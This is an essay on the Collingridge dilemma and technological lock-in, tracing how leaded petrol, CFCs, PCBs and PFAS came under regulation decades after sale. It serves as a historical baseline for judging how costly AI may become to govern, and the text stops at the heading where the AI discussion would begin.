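# The Collingridge dilemma and the rising cost of controlling AI

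## What the Collingridge dilemma says and why technologies become costly to control

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has spread and change has become slow and expensive. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now often cited in work on responsible innovation, the field concerned with how scientists, firms and funders should answer for what they develop. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that many who cite the dilemma go little further into Collingridge's work. Much of that work concerns why control becomes expensive and what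 a society can do early on to keep it easier. "Control" here means any deliberate change to a technology or its use, from a design rule to a ban.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms that Collingridge started from. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Early in a technology's life the first condition fails, which Collingridge called the prediction horn of the dilemma. Later the second fails, which is the control horn. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify a further assumption, that somebody has the power to act. Even when the evidence is good and the remedy is easy, a government or firm still has to apply it.

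### The motor car in 1908 and afterwards

Collingridge's example is the motor car. In 1908, he argued, people could still have easily changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. By the time he wrote, those effects were well known but very hard to change.

The British Parliament debated motor cars that same summer, and the speeches in Hansard (1908), the official record, only partly support him. Britain then had about 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles. The main complaint was dust. Lord Willoughby told the House of Lords that it had spoiled the produce of a market gardener at Brentford. He also cited 932 motor accidents with 215 deaths, a count taken from the newspapers of 1907, and worried about horse-breeding and the army's supply of horses. In the House of Commons, one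 member wanted the government to warn manufacturers that it would stop registering cars able to exceed twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning from the roads any vehicle that could exceed fifteen on level ground. Both proposals would have regulated design, and with so few cars in use they would have been cheap by later standards. But Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, who spoke for the motorists, was already warning that drastic legislation would hit many workers and a large amount of capital.

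So people in 1908 did know that cars caused harm, and control was already costly. But they argued mostly about dust and collisions, and the cure for the dust made later control harder because it gave cars a road network built to suit them. Papers Past's *The Dust Nuisance*, a magazine article of October 1912, reports that road builders had laid dustless surfaces "throughout the length and breadth of the land", mainly with money from a special tax on motoring. It also insists that roads must suit the traffic.

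Half a century later, the British government report *Traffic in Towns* (1963) put road deaths in 1962 at 6,709, roughly thirty times Lord Willoughby's newspaper count. It expected that most voters would soon own cars and that governments would be preoccupied with their wishes. It concluded that Britain would need "a different sort of city" to live at peace with the car. A limit on engine speed in 1908 would have reduced a small industry's sales, but by 1963 the remedies under discussion included rebuilding towns.

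### Why Collingridge rejected better forecasting

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by using Bayesian decision theory to forecast a new technology's effects. In this method, a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each choice, multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, adds up the results, and takes the choice with the highest total. The method suits decisions under risk, where the decision-maker can at least list the possible outcomes. Under ignorance, the decision-maker can't. An official in 1908 could have assigned a probability to worse dust or fewer cavalry horses, but not to leaded petrol, which no refiner yet sold.

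Behind this, as Croy explains, lay the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a theory true and that they learn by finding their mistakes. Collingridge carried the idea over to decisions. Nobody can justify a decision about a new technology in advance, so the sensible course is to choose in such a way that mistakes are easy to find and undo. He called such decisions corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. (AI safety researchers use the same word for a system that accepts correction from its operators. Collingridge's sense applies to decisions.)

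A town that wants better public transport could lease ten buses for a year or build a tramway. If the bus route is a bad one, the town will see it in the takings within months and can let the lease lapse. A tramway takes years to build, so the town would take years to discover the mistake, and correcting it would mean digging up track. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision the control cost, which is low for the buses and high for the tramway. Where nobody can estimate it beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money.

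A choice is insensitive to error when people can find and fix a mistake quickly and the corrected option ends up worth nearly as much as the right one. Suppose the best route would have brought the town 100 units of benefit over ten years. If the town picks the wrong bus route, corrects it after the first year and still gets 95, the error hardly matters. A tramway on the wrong street that brings only 40 is far more sensitive to error.

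Flexibility means keeping options open. Many small units give more flexibility than one large installation, since the town can move three buses without moving the other seven. Collingridge regarded making corrigible decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as equivalent. Genus and Stirling, however, distinguish corrigibility, which is how easily people can fix a particular error, from controllability, which is how effectively, cheaply and promptly a society can redirect a technology as a whole.

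Flexibility costs money because a town that keeps its options open gives up some economies of scale. Ten buses, for example, may cost more per passenger than a full tram. Croy objects that nobody can say how much flexibility is worth buying without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge's own use of the term "control costs" is confusing. In a passage that Croy quotes, he writes that controllability and corrigibility come at the price of "high control costs", meaning the expense of staying flexible, which arises before any mistake has come to light. Here, control cost means the expense that arises afterwards, which grows as a technology spreads.

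### Sources of rigidity

The most general reason Collingridge gave for that growth is entrenchment, in which other technologies, firms and habits adjust to a technology, so that changing it means changing them too. The car's entrenchment was beginning to show in 1908, when a member of the Commons complained that the cost of maintaining main roads had risen by as much as 60 per cent in some counties over six years. According to Hansard, the minister could not say how much of this was due to motor traffic. *Locked into the car* (2018), a report by Australia's learned academies (ACOLA), describes a much later stage, in which the car had shaped land use, the pace of life and the choice to live in the country. A family that bought a house thirty kilometres from work because it owned a car has adjusted to the car just as a petrol station has, so a heavy tax on driving would also lower the value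 of its house.

Competition can also make technologies harder to control. Collingridge thought that rivalry between firms, countries or regional blocs often narrows the options, because competitors who share a picture of the future race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. The early car industry is a fair example. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) reports in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that petrol engines seem to have gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and increased its lead through their production runs.

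Competition from a new technology can also strengthen the old one for a time. Pearson (2016) describes an example in *Path dependence & path creation*. As electric light became a serious competitor, British gas companies joined forces in 1901 to fight the holder of the patent on the incandescent gas mantle. They won, cheap and sturdy mantles spread, and electric light did not match gas on price until 1920.

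Large-scale technologies typically have long lead times, large units, high capital intensity and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge studied these features in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

A long lead time delays evidence about how well a technology works. Suppose that a nuclear power station takes ten years to build and that a utility orders one every two years. The utility will have placed five orders before the first station produces any electricity and before it learns how well the design runs. It must also forecast demand ten years ahead, and high forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Collingridge called this loop the hedging circle.

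The size of a technology's units determines how much has to change at once. A landlord can rebuild a street of small houses one by one and learn from the first. A fault in a tower block's structural system affects every household, and the landlord cannot replace the lower floors and keep the rest.

Capital-intensive technologies are hard to control because they require most of their spending up front. A large irrigation dam incurs most of its lifetime cost before the first field gets any water. That money is a sunk cost, which the owners cannot recover by stopping. From then on, they compare the modest cost of running the dam with the full cost of any alternative, so they keep the dam in cases where they would have chosen the alternative at the planning stage.

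Specialised infrastructure, such as railway track, is equipment that serves one technology and little else. Trains built for one gauge, the distance between the rails, cannot simply run on another, so a company that wants to change its gauge must replace track and rolling stock together. A gauge is also worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, according to *Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history.

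Firms choose large, capital-intensive systems because these often lower the cost of each unit of output. Genus and Stirling stress that size and capital intensity also make a mistaken choice slow and expensive to correct.

Expert dogmatism contributes to both halves of the dilemma by delaying the discovery of harm and the response to it. Collingridge held that experts who work for large organisations and governments tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical. Funding favours some interests over others, secrecy rules shield key facts from criticism, and a handful of people can dominate a field. He named this last problem after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings came to determine a mistaken threshold for safe exposure, although the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had long since called lead as serious a menace to public health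 as infectious disease, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

### How early adopters fix the outcome

Collingridge's list explains why an established technology is hard to change, but not how it became established ahead of its rivals. Arthur (1989) gave the best-known answer to that question in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Some technologies show increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each person who adopts one makes it more attractive to the next. Pearson lists four sources of these returns in Arthur's work: scale, because long production runs lower the price; learning, because makers and users improve with practice; adaptation, because people adjust to what they expect to prevail; and network effects, because a technology becomes more useful to each user as others join. These returns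 can lead to lock-in, in which a technology persists even if an alternative would have been better.

Arthur's article gives a numerical example, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint in *Path Dependence*. Technology A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and gains 1 unit for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 units at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first person to choose compares 10 with 4 and takes A. That raises A's value slightly and leaves B's at 4, so everyone after that also takes A. If the two had equal numbers of adopters, B would be worth more than A once each had more than thirty. After a hundred people have adopted A, it is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 34 if the same hundred had adopted it.

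The same numbers give a rough measure of how the cost of control rises. Suppose a government wants newcomers to take B, and pays each of them just enough to make up the difference until B is attractive without the subsidy. Everyone who already has A keeps it.

| People already using A | Value of A to a newcomer | Payment to the first adopter of B | Newcomers who need a payment | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
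| 0 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 13 | 9 | 30 | 139.5 |
| 60 | 16 | 12 | 40 | 246 |
| 90 | 19 | 15 | 50 | 382.5 |

After ninety adoptions, the redirection costs six times as much as it would have at the start, not counting sunk capital or the expense of moving the ninety existing users. A small payment of 10 units per person would have been more than enough at the start, but it would attract nobody once ninety people were using A. This is why Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do little to shift a market after lock-in.

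Anyone who knew those figures could predict the winner, but in Arthur's fuller model the winner depends on chance. Half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each person values their favourite 9 units above the other technology, and each adoption of a technology adds 2 units to its value. While the two are close, people follow their own taste. Once A leads by five adopters, its lead is worth 10 extra units, enough to outweigh a preference for B, and everybody chooses A from then on. According to the technical note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the general rule is that A locks in when its lead exceeds the strength of the opposing preference divided by the value of one more adopter, which here is 9/2, or 4.5. Until then, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. With these numbers, it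 takes 25 choices on average for either technology to get five ahead, and if A is three ahead, it already has an 80 per cent chance of taking the whole market.

Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma have a counterpart here. Before one technology wins, even an observer who knows everyone's tastes cannot tell which it will be, and afterwards small inducements have no effect. This uncertainty is narrower than Collingridge's because it covers which technology wins but not the harms it causes. Not all technologies behave this way. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the best dam sites first, and Arthur showed that when returns diminish like this, rival technologies share the market.

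Economists disagree about how often markets lock in to the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis think it happens rarely or never. They argue that in the numerical case, an owner of B would have good reason to subsidise the early adopters. On the figures above, that would take 63 units, for a technology that is eventually worth 14 units more to each of a hundred users. Adopters can also look ahead, and B is the natural choice if each expects a hundred others to follow. Arthur answered that expectations can make lock-in worse, presumably because people join whatever they think others will join.

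The historical examples have not held up well. In 1983 Arthur cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard was 35 per cent faster than the standard QWERTY layout. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most such claims to August Dvorak's own writings and found that Dvorak had supervised the US Navy study that people usually cite in support. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year head start and still lost to VHS, whose tapes ran longer.

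This criticism seriously weakens the idea that markets often pick the inferior product, but it weakens Collingridge's argument much less. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a milder kind of path dependence, in which people choose sensibly given what they know, learn later that another path would have been better, and find it costly to change. They accept that this is very common, and the Collingridge dilemma requires nothing more. Their remedy for lock-in is an entrepreneur who profits by moving everyone to the better technology, but that works only where the people who gain can pay. A carmaker, for example, could not have charged the Brentford market gardener for clean produce. Where the harm falls on bystanders, it is up to governments to bring about the change. Pearson reads the history of energy as showing that escape from lock-in is possible but usually takes deliberate action by firms,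 governments or both.

### The claim about AI

The question is whether AI is becoming costly to control faster than chemicals did. Chemicals such as leaded petrol and the CFC refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer are a useful comparison because historians can date both the evidence of harm and the response.

How easily people can control a technology depends partly on when its harms become known. If a fast-spreading technology's harms appear within months, people may be able to change it while that is still easy, but they may not get that chance with a slower-spreading one whose harms take thirty years to appear.

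Another thing to estimate is how much firms and governments have invested, and how much of that they could recover or put to other uses if they stopped. How much users would lose if the technology were withdrawn needs a separate estimate, because they may be able to replace a product within a week even if investors spent heavily on it, and a cheap product may have no substitute.

The last question is whether governments still act when control has become expensive. A high cost makes them less likely to act, but a government willing to bear it can still control a technology long after control has stopped being cheap.

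## Setting a baseline from leaded petrol, CFCs, PCBs and PFAS

The baseline comes from four groups of chemicals. Refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engine knock, in which the fuel ignites too early. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oils that barely burn, so manufacturers filled electrical transformers and capacitors with them. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are thousands of compounds with strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. They repel water and grease, and companies put them in frying pans, outdoor clothing, food packaging and firefighting foam.

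Five dates matter in each case: the first sale, the first credible warning of harm, the point when users widely depended on the product, the first binding control that lasted, and the effective end of use. Many of these dates come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies from 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the 2001 cases together, reports that regulators often took decades to act on a known problem, and in some cases more than a century.

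### Leaded petrol

Health officials were warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime research on tetraethyl lead as a weapon, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, the company chemist who had found the additive and who later invented CFCs, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The European Environment Agency recounts this exchange in its chapter on lead. Sales began in February 1923 (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*), and Midgley expected them to bring in about $36 million a year.

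In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, but the bans did not last, and people forgot them. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had covered the earlier bans.

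The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. He had meant it to run for several days and to cover alternatives to lead, but it ended in less than seven hours without discussing them. Ethyl, the company that General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that conditions might be very different once leaded petrol was in wide use and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It said the research must continue. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies.

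Most of that money went to Robert Kehoe, whose mistaken safety threshold came up earlier. Kehoe was simultaneously a professor in Cincinnati, the director of a laboratory funded by the lead industry, and Ethyl's medical director. In early studies he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same plant, found lead in the excreta of both groups, and concluded that it could not be doing much harm. But both groups had been breathing lead, so comparing them could not reveal an effect. When critics pointed this out, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and took it as proof that lead in the body was natural. According to Kovarik, his research set the thresholds for lead poisoning at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and the adult figure remained in use in American workplaces until 1980. By the early 1990s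 the US level of concern for children was 10.

The geochemist Clair Patterson broke this monopoly. While trying to measure the age of the Earth, he found lead contaminating all his samples. In a 1965 article, he argued that the lead levels typical of modern people were far from natural. Kehoe reviewed the article and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

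Leaded petrol had alternatives in 1925, though their cost is hard to pin down. Blending 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol into petrol stopped knock as well as lead did, and enough lead to treat a gallon cost a penny. Ford told one member of the committee that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the country could have avoided lead for very little, because each gallon of blend would have contained 1 to 4 cents' worth of alcohol, before subtracting the cost of the petrol it replaced. Midgley had used a figure of two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste, which would have raised the cost of the alcohol in each gallon of blend to between 20 and 40 cents, far more than the cost of the lead.

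By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Carmakers had built high-compression engines, which got more power from the fuel but needed high-octane petrol, and adding lead was the cheapest way for refiners to make it. Ethyl also refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices or sold alcohol blends, until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940.

The carmakers eventually ended this arrangement themselves. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act. These converters need unleaded petrol because lead ruins the platinum inside them. Germany limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre from 1972 and to 0.15 from 1976. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued health-based limits in December 1973 and defended them in court until 1976.

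Type Investigations (2000) dates the American ban on leaded petrol to 1986, while the European Environment Agency dates the end of the phase-out to 1995. The EPA's 1986 limit removed most of the remaining lead, and a legal ban on the rest followed a decade later. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, but small propeller planes still use it.

### CFCs

When CFCs went on sale in 1931, they looked like a safety improvement because they replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. But CFC molecules are so stable that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. Scientists had only recently begun to worry about the ozone layer. According to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary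 Principle* (2021), Paul Crutzen and others had warned in the early 1970s that nitrogen from human activities could damage it, and supersonic airliners were an early concern.

The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, when nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The European Community agreed to a voluntary limit on production a year later, according to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption, and they soon tightened it to a full phase-out. Industrial countries stopped by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from small exemptions.

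The availability of substitutes determined much of this timing. Aerosol makers could switch to hydrocarbon gases or hand pumps, which cost little, but makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had no such easy replacement. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began looking for one in the 1970s and largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. This made commercial sense, because a substitute that cost several times as much as a CFC would find no buyers while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it endorsed international limits. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

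Substitutes for CFCs in aerosols came before the bans, but in refrigeration the prospect of a ban gave producers a reason to develop them. The usual account, that governments could ban CFCs because substitutes existed, is therefore only half right. The prospect of a ban also changed what producers wanted, since a company with a patented substitute gains when governments outlaw the cheap original. The main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

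Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Mégie (2006) points out that scientists raised the issue in the early 1970s but governments adopted international rules only in the mid-1980s. Mégie argues that stricter measures from the start would have prevented or shortened the damage at modest extra cost.

### PCBs and PFAS

Industrial production of PCBs began in 1929, according to *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants*. It dates the first description of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, to 1899, but PCBs were not yet on sale, so related chemicals must have been involved. A better date for the first warning is 1937, when animal tests gave results that the European Environment Agency thinks regulators "might have taken" more seriously. For decades PCBs seemed a hazard only to factory workers, because most PCB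 oil was sealed inside equipment. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen, who had been looking for the pesticide DDT, reported PCBs in wildlife.

By 1972, Sweden had passed a law against making, importing or using PCBs, according to *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants*. The United States banned their manufacture in 1979. An international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, followed in 2001 and aims to eliminate the remaining PCB products by 2028, according to *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air*.

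But a ban on production stops new PCBs without removing those already in the world. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners halved their use of lead, whereas polar bears in East Greenland had as much PCB in their blubber in 2013 as in 1983, according to research quoted in *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology*. Factories outside China and the Soviet Union made about 1.5 million tons of PCBs in total, yet *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* cites an inventory of 14 million tonnes of contaminated equipment and waste oil still awaiting destruction. Destroying it all at $1,000 to $5,000 a tonne would cost $14 billion to $70 billion, while the main international fund had less than $1 billion for all such pollutants.

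PFAS raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. DuPont began selling Teflon in 1946, and 3M sold related compounds for fabrics and paper from the 1950s. In 1961 DuPont's own toxicologists found that PFAS used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In the 1970s 3M found PFAS in its workers' blood. Regulators learned little of this until the late 1990s. In 2000, under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, one of the most widespread PFAS. In 2002 the EPA imposed a weak control, requiring companies to notify it before they resumed making or importing most PFOS-related chemicals. The European Union restricted PFOS more strictly in 2006.

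Producers often replaced the PFAS that regulators restricted with other PFAS, so regulators have tried to control the whole group. Five European countries proposed an EU-wide restriction on nearly all PFAS in January 2023. The European Chemicals Agency's scientific committees were due to finish evaluating it by the end of 2026, after which the European Commission must draft the law and member states must vote on it. France has banned PFAS in cosmetics, most clothing and ski wax since January 2026. Minnesota will ban them in almost all products from 2032, except where the use is currently unavoidable. EU limits on PFAS in drinking water took effect in January 2026. The United States set its own limits for six PFAS in 2024, but the EPA said a year later that it would keep only those for PFOS and a similar compound, PFOA, and give water companies until 2031 to comply.

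Estimates of the clean-up cost vary enormously, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about future emissions. The Forever Lobbying Project, a group of European journalists, published two figures for Europe in January 2025. Cleaning up only the older, better-known PFAS, with no new emissions, would cost about €95 billion over twenty years. If emissions continue and the clean-up has to include the newer, smaller molecules, which are much harder to filter out of water, the cost rises to about €2 trillion. A study for the European Commission, published in January 2026, estimated that continued pollution would cost society about €440 billion by 2050, and that stopping emissions by 2040 would save €110 billion of that. None of these figures is precise, but in both sources the cost depends heavily on how soon emissions stop.

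### Half a century from sale to control

The table gives the dates and the gaps between them in years. The dates for wide dependence are the least precise, because nobody recorded exactly when, for example, refrigerators came to depend on CFCs. The date for leaded petrol is based on market share. The others mark roughly when each product had become standard in its main uses. A minus sign means that the events happened in the opposite order.

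| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | PCBs | PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1923 | 1931 | 1929 | 1946 |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 | 1937 | 1961 |
| Wide dependence | 1937 | about 1950 | about 1950 | about 1970 |
| First lasting control | 1972 (Germany) | 1978 (US) | 1972 (Sweden) | 2002 (US) |
| Effective end of use | 2021 (cars) | 2010 | not reached | not reached |
| Sale to warning | −1 | 43 | 8 | 15 |
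| Warning to dependence | 15 | −24 | 13 | 9 |
| Dependence to control | 35 | 28 | 22 | 32 |
| Warning to control | 50 | 4 | 35 | 41 |
| Sale to control | 49 | 47 | 43 | 56 |
| Control to end of use | 49 | 32 | 54 so far | 24 so far |

In all four cases, control came 43 to 56 years after the first sale and at least two decades after people had come to depend on the product. This delay depended as much on when governments acquired the means to act as on the chemicals themselves. Three of the products went on sale within eight years of one another, and governments first controlled all three in the 1970s, when they were building environmental agencies. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that before 1970 no US federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. The two had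 drafted the EPA's lead rule as young employees, mainly because nobody else was available. If a chemical with the same harms had gone on sale in 1960, governments might have controlled it after only fifteen years.

The time from warning to control varies much more, from 4 to 50 years, and depends on what counts as a warning. Evidence of widespread contamination, or of a threat to the whole planet, reached the public in about 1965 for lead, 1966 for PCBs, 1974 for CFCs and 2000 for PFAS. The first lasting control followed two to seven years later in each case. These dates are easy to choose with hindsight, and four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that most of the delay came before the evidence was public and independent of the industry.

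### Whether ignorance was the obstacle

CFCs fit the Collingridge dilemma closely. Nobody knew before 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer, and by then refrigeration had depended on them for a generation. Yet CFCs had the shortest delay of the four between warning and control.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes this kind of ignorance, which is shared by a whole society, from institutional ignorance, in which somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not. PFAS were a case of institutional ignorance for nearly forty years, because the first evidence of harm was in company files. Requiring companies to disclose their test results would have helped regulators, whereas better forecasting would have done little.

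Leaded petrol fits neither description. The Surgeon General was warned before the first sale and asked General Motors the right question. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Henderson came close to stating the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book, and early enough for the government to act.

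A defender of Collingridge could reply that the dilemma requires only that people know too little to justify control. Despite the warnings, nobody in 1925 could show that lead from exhausts harmed the public. The techniques that Patterson later used to measure contamination did not exist yet, and the pediatrician Herbert Needleman did not publish his study linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ until 1979. This is a fair point, and officials in 1925 did face uncertainty about the size of the harm.

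But the uncertainty lasted because of choices. The 1925 committee identified the missing evidence and asked for research to supply it, but the government left that research to the companies selling the product. The outcome also depended on who had the burden of proof. At the conference, the public health scientists wanted the industry to show that leaded petrol was safe, while Ethyl's president asked them to show that it was dangerous. Under the scientists' rule, the same evidence would have kept lead out of petrol. Where officials set aside an early warning, as with lead, the obstacles were the burden of proof, the industry's hold over research, and the absence of an agency with the power to act, rather than ignorance of the danger.

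PCBs fall in between. The 1937 tests gave grounds for protecting workers and doing more research, but Jensen's discovery of PCBs in wildlife was a surprise. Even so, the European Environment Agency argues that chemists could have foreseen some of the danger without knowing what the harm would be. PCBs and CFCs were new to nature, were known to be persistent, and would spread everywhere once released. Anyone who knew this could have worked out that any problem would take many years to go away. In Collingridge's terms, people could have known that the control cost would be high even while they were ignorant of the harm.

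### Forecasts of what control would cost

People who argue that control has become too expensive usually rely on a forecast, and the forecasts for leaded petrol were poor. When the EPA proposed its limits, the industry testified that they would endanger as many as fifty refineries. Bridbord and Hanson report that one small, older refinery closed, purportedly because of the rules. The EPA estimated that the country would lose 30,000 barrels of oil a day by removing lead. In a full-page newspaper advertisement during the 1973 oil crisis, the industry put the figure at one million, about 33 times as much.

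Germany provides something close to a test. In 1975 a committee of the European Parliament refused to support a limit of 0.15 grams of lead per litre, partly because refiners would have had to invest heavily. Germany imposed the same limit on schedule the following year, and according to the European Environment Agency the cost to its economy seems to have been insignificant.

Regulators like to tell these stories, so a broader sample is useful. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later findings for 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. People cite this result more often than the one about unit costs, meaning the cost per ton of pollution removed or per factory brought into compliance. For ordinary rules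 by the EPA and the US workplace-safety agency, the unit-cost forecasts were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates.

The two results differ because the forecasters often got the quantity wrong. Suppose an agency expects a rule to make 100 factories fit filters at $1 million each. If only 60 do so, because some already had filters and others ignored the rule, the total is $60 million instead of $100 million. The forecast total was far too high even though each filter cost as much as expected, and fitting fewer filters probably brought less benefit too. Unit costs were consistently below the forecast only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Harrington and colleagues attribute this largely to new technology that the forecasters had not anticipated.

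Later studies have weakened the popular version further. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 federal rules and found that agencies had overestimated the costs of 16 and underestimated those of 12. In 2014 EPA economists re-examined five of the agency's rules and found some signs of overestimation, but too little data on actual costs to draw a firm conclusion. These studies mostly test government forecasts, so they provide little evidence about industry forecasts, which were much less accurate in the case of lead.

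So there is no good reason to halve every cost forecast. Discounting a forecast is better justified where a rule gives firms a reason to invent substitutes and leaves them free to choose how to comply, as the CFC phase-out did. Forecasts made before such a rule tend to be based on the cost of existing substitutes, and companies have sometimes decided not to look for others. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee saying that the firm would not spend $100 million to develop a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off.

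Forecasts of this kind also leave out clean-up, which can be the larger part of the control cost for persistent chemicals. A cost estimate for a PCB ban in the 1970s would have covered new transformer fluids and lost sales, but not the destruction of the 14 million tonnes of contaminated equipment and oil that still remain. Chemical makers have often overestimated the cost of stopping a chemical, but undoing the effects of PCBs and PFAS has cost far more than anyone planned for.

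### Famous failures and false alarms

All four chemicals are in the baseline because they turned out to be harmful on a very large scale, so they are a biased sample of technologies, and even of technologies that someone warned about. Chemicals that regulators stopped before anyone depended on them leave no long history to write, and neither do chemicals that drew an early warning and then proved harmless. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013) acknowledges in its introduction that most of the cases in both volumes are false negatives, in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

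This selection makes delays look longer than they typically are, because it leaves out harms that were controlled quickly. It also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were at the time. Suppose the Public Health Service had received twenty warnings about new products in the 1920s, all as plausible as Clark's, and two proved right. Historians would later write about those two, and their readers would wonder how anyone could have ignored them. An official who had acted on all twenty would have been wrong eighteen times. Nobody seems to have counted how many such warnings there actually were, or how many proved right.

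The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, addresses part of this gap. It opens with a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false positives, meaning that a government regulated a risk that later proved not to exist. They accepted only four: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a maize blight in the southern United States. In most of the others, they found that the risk was real, that scientists still disagreed about it, or that no government had regulated it.

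The result shows that many well-known "false alarms" were not false, but it does not show that precaution is wrong only 4 times in 88. Hansen and Tickner started from a list that critics had compiled, so they measured how accurate the critics were, not how often regulators err. False positives are also hard to identify. Once a government has banned a chemical, researchers have less reason to keep studying it, so an unnecessary ban can remain in place without anyone noticing.

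False alarms can do harm too. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme within about ten weeks, whereas the error with leaded petrol lasted half a century. The vaccination decision was corrigible in Collingridge's sense, although stopping the programme did not help the people who had already fallen ill.

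## Judging how soon AI's harms become known

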